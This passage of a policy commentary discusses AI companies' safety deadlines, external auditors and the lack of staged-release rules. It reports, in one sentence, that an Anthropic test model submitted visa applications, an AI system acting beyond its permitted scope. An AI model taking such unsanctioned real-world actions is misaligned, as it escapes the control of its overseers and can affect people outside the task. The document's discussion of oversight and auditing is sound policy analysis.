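| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
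| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns a model's own behavior more than how customers use it.

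None of these commitments covers who gets a model first, how many people may use it or what must happen before access widens. A company could meet every deadline and still release its next model to everyone at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force was reacting to an incident, whereas a planned phase would be designed to find problems early.

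The new auditors could do some of the work needed in a phase run by a regulator. A company could let its auditor read the logs of a partner-only release and publish the counts before access widened. Under the December commitments, the company decides whether to allow this, and it also hires the auditor.
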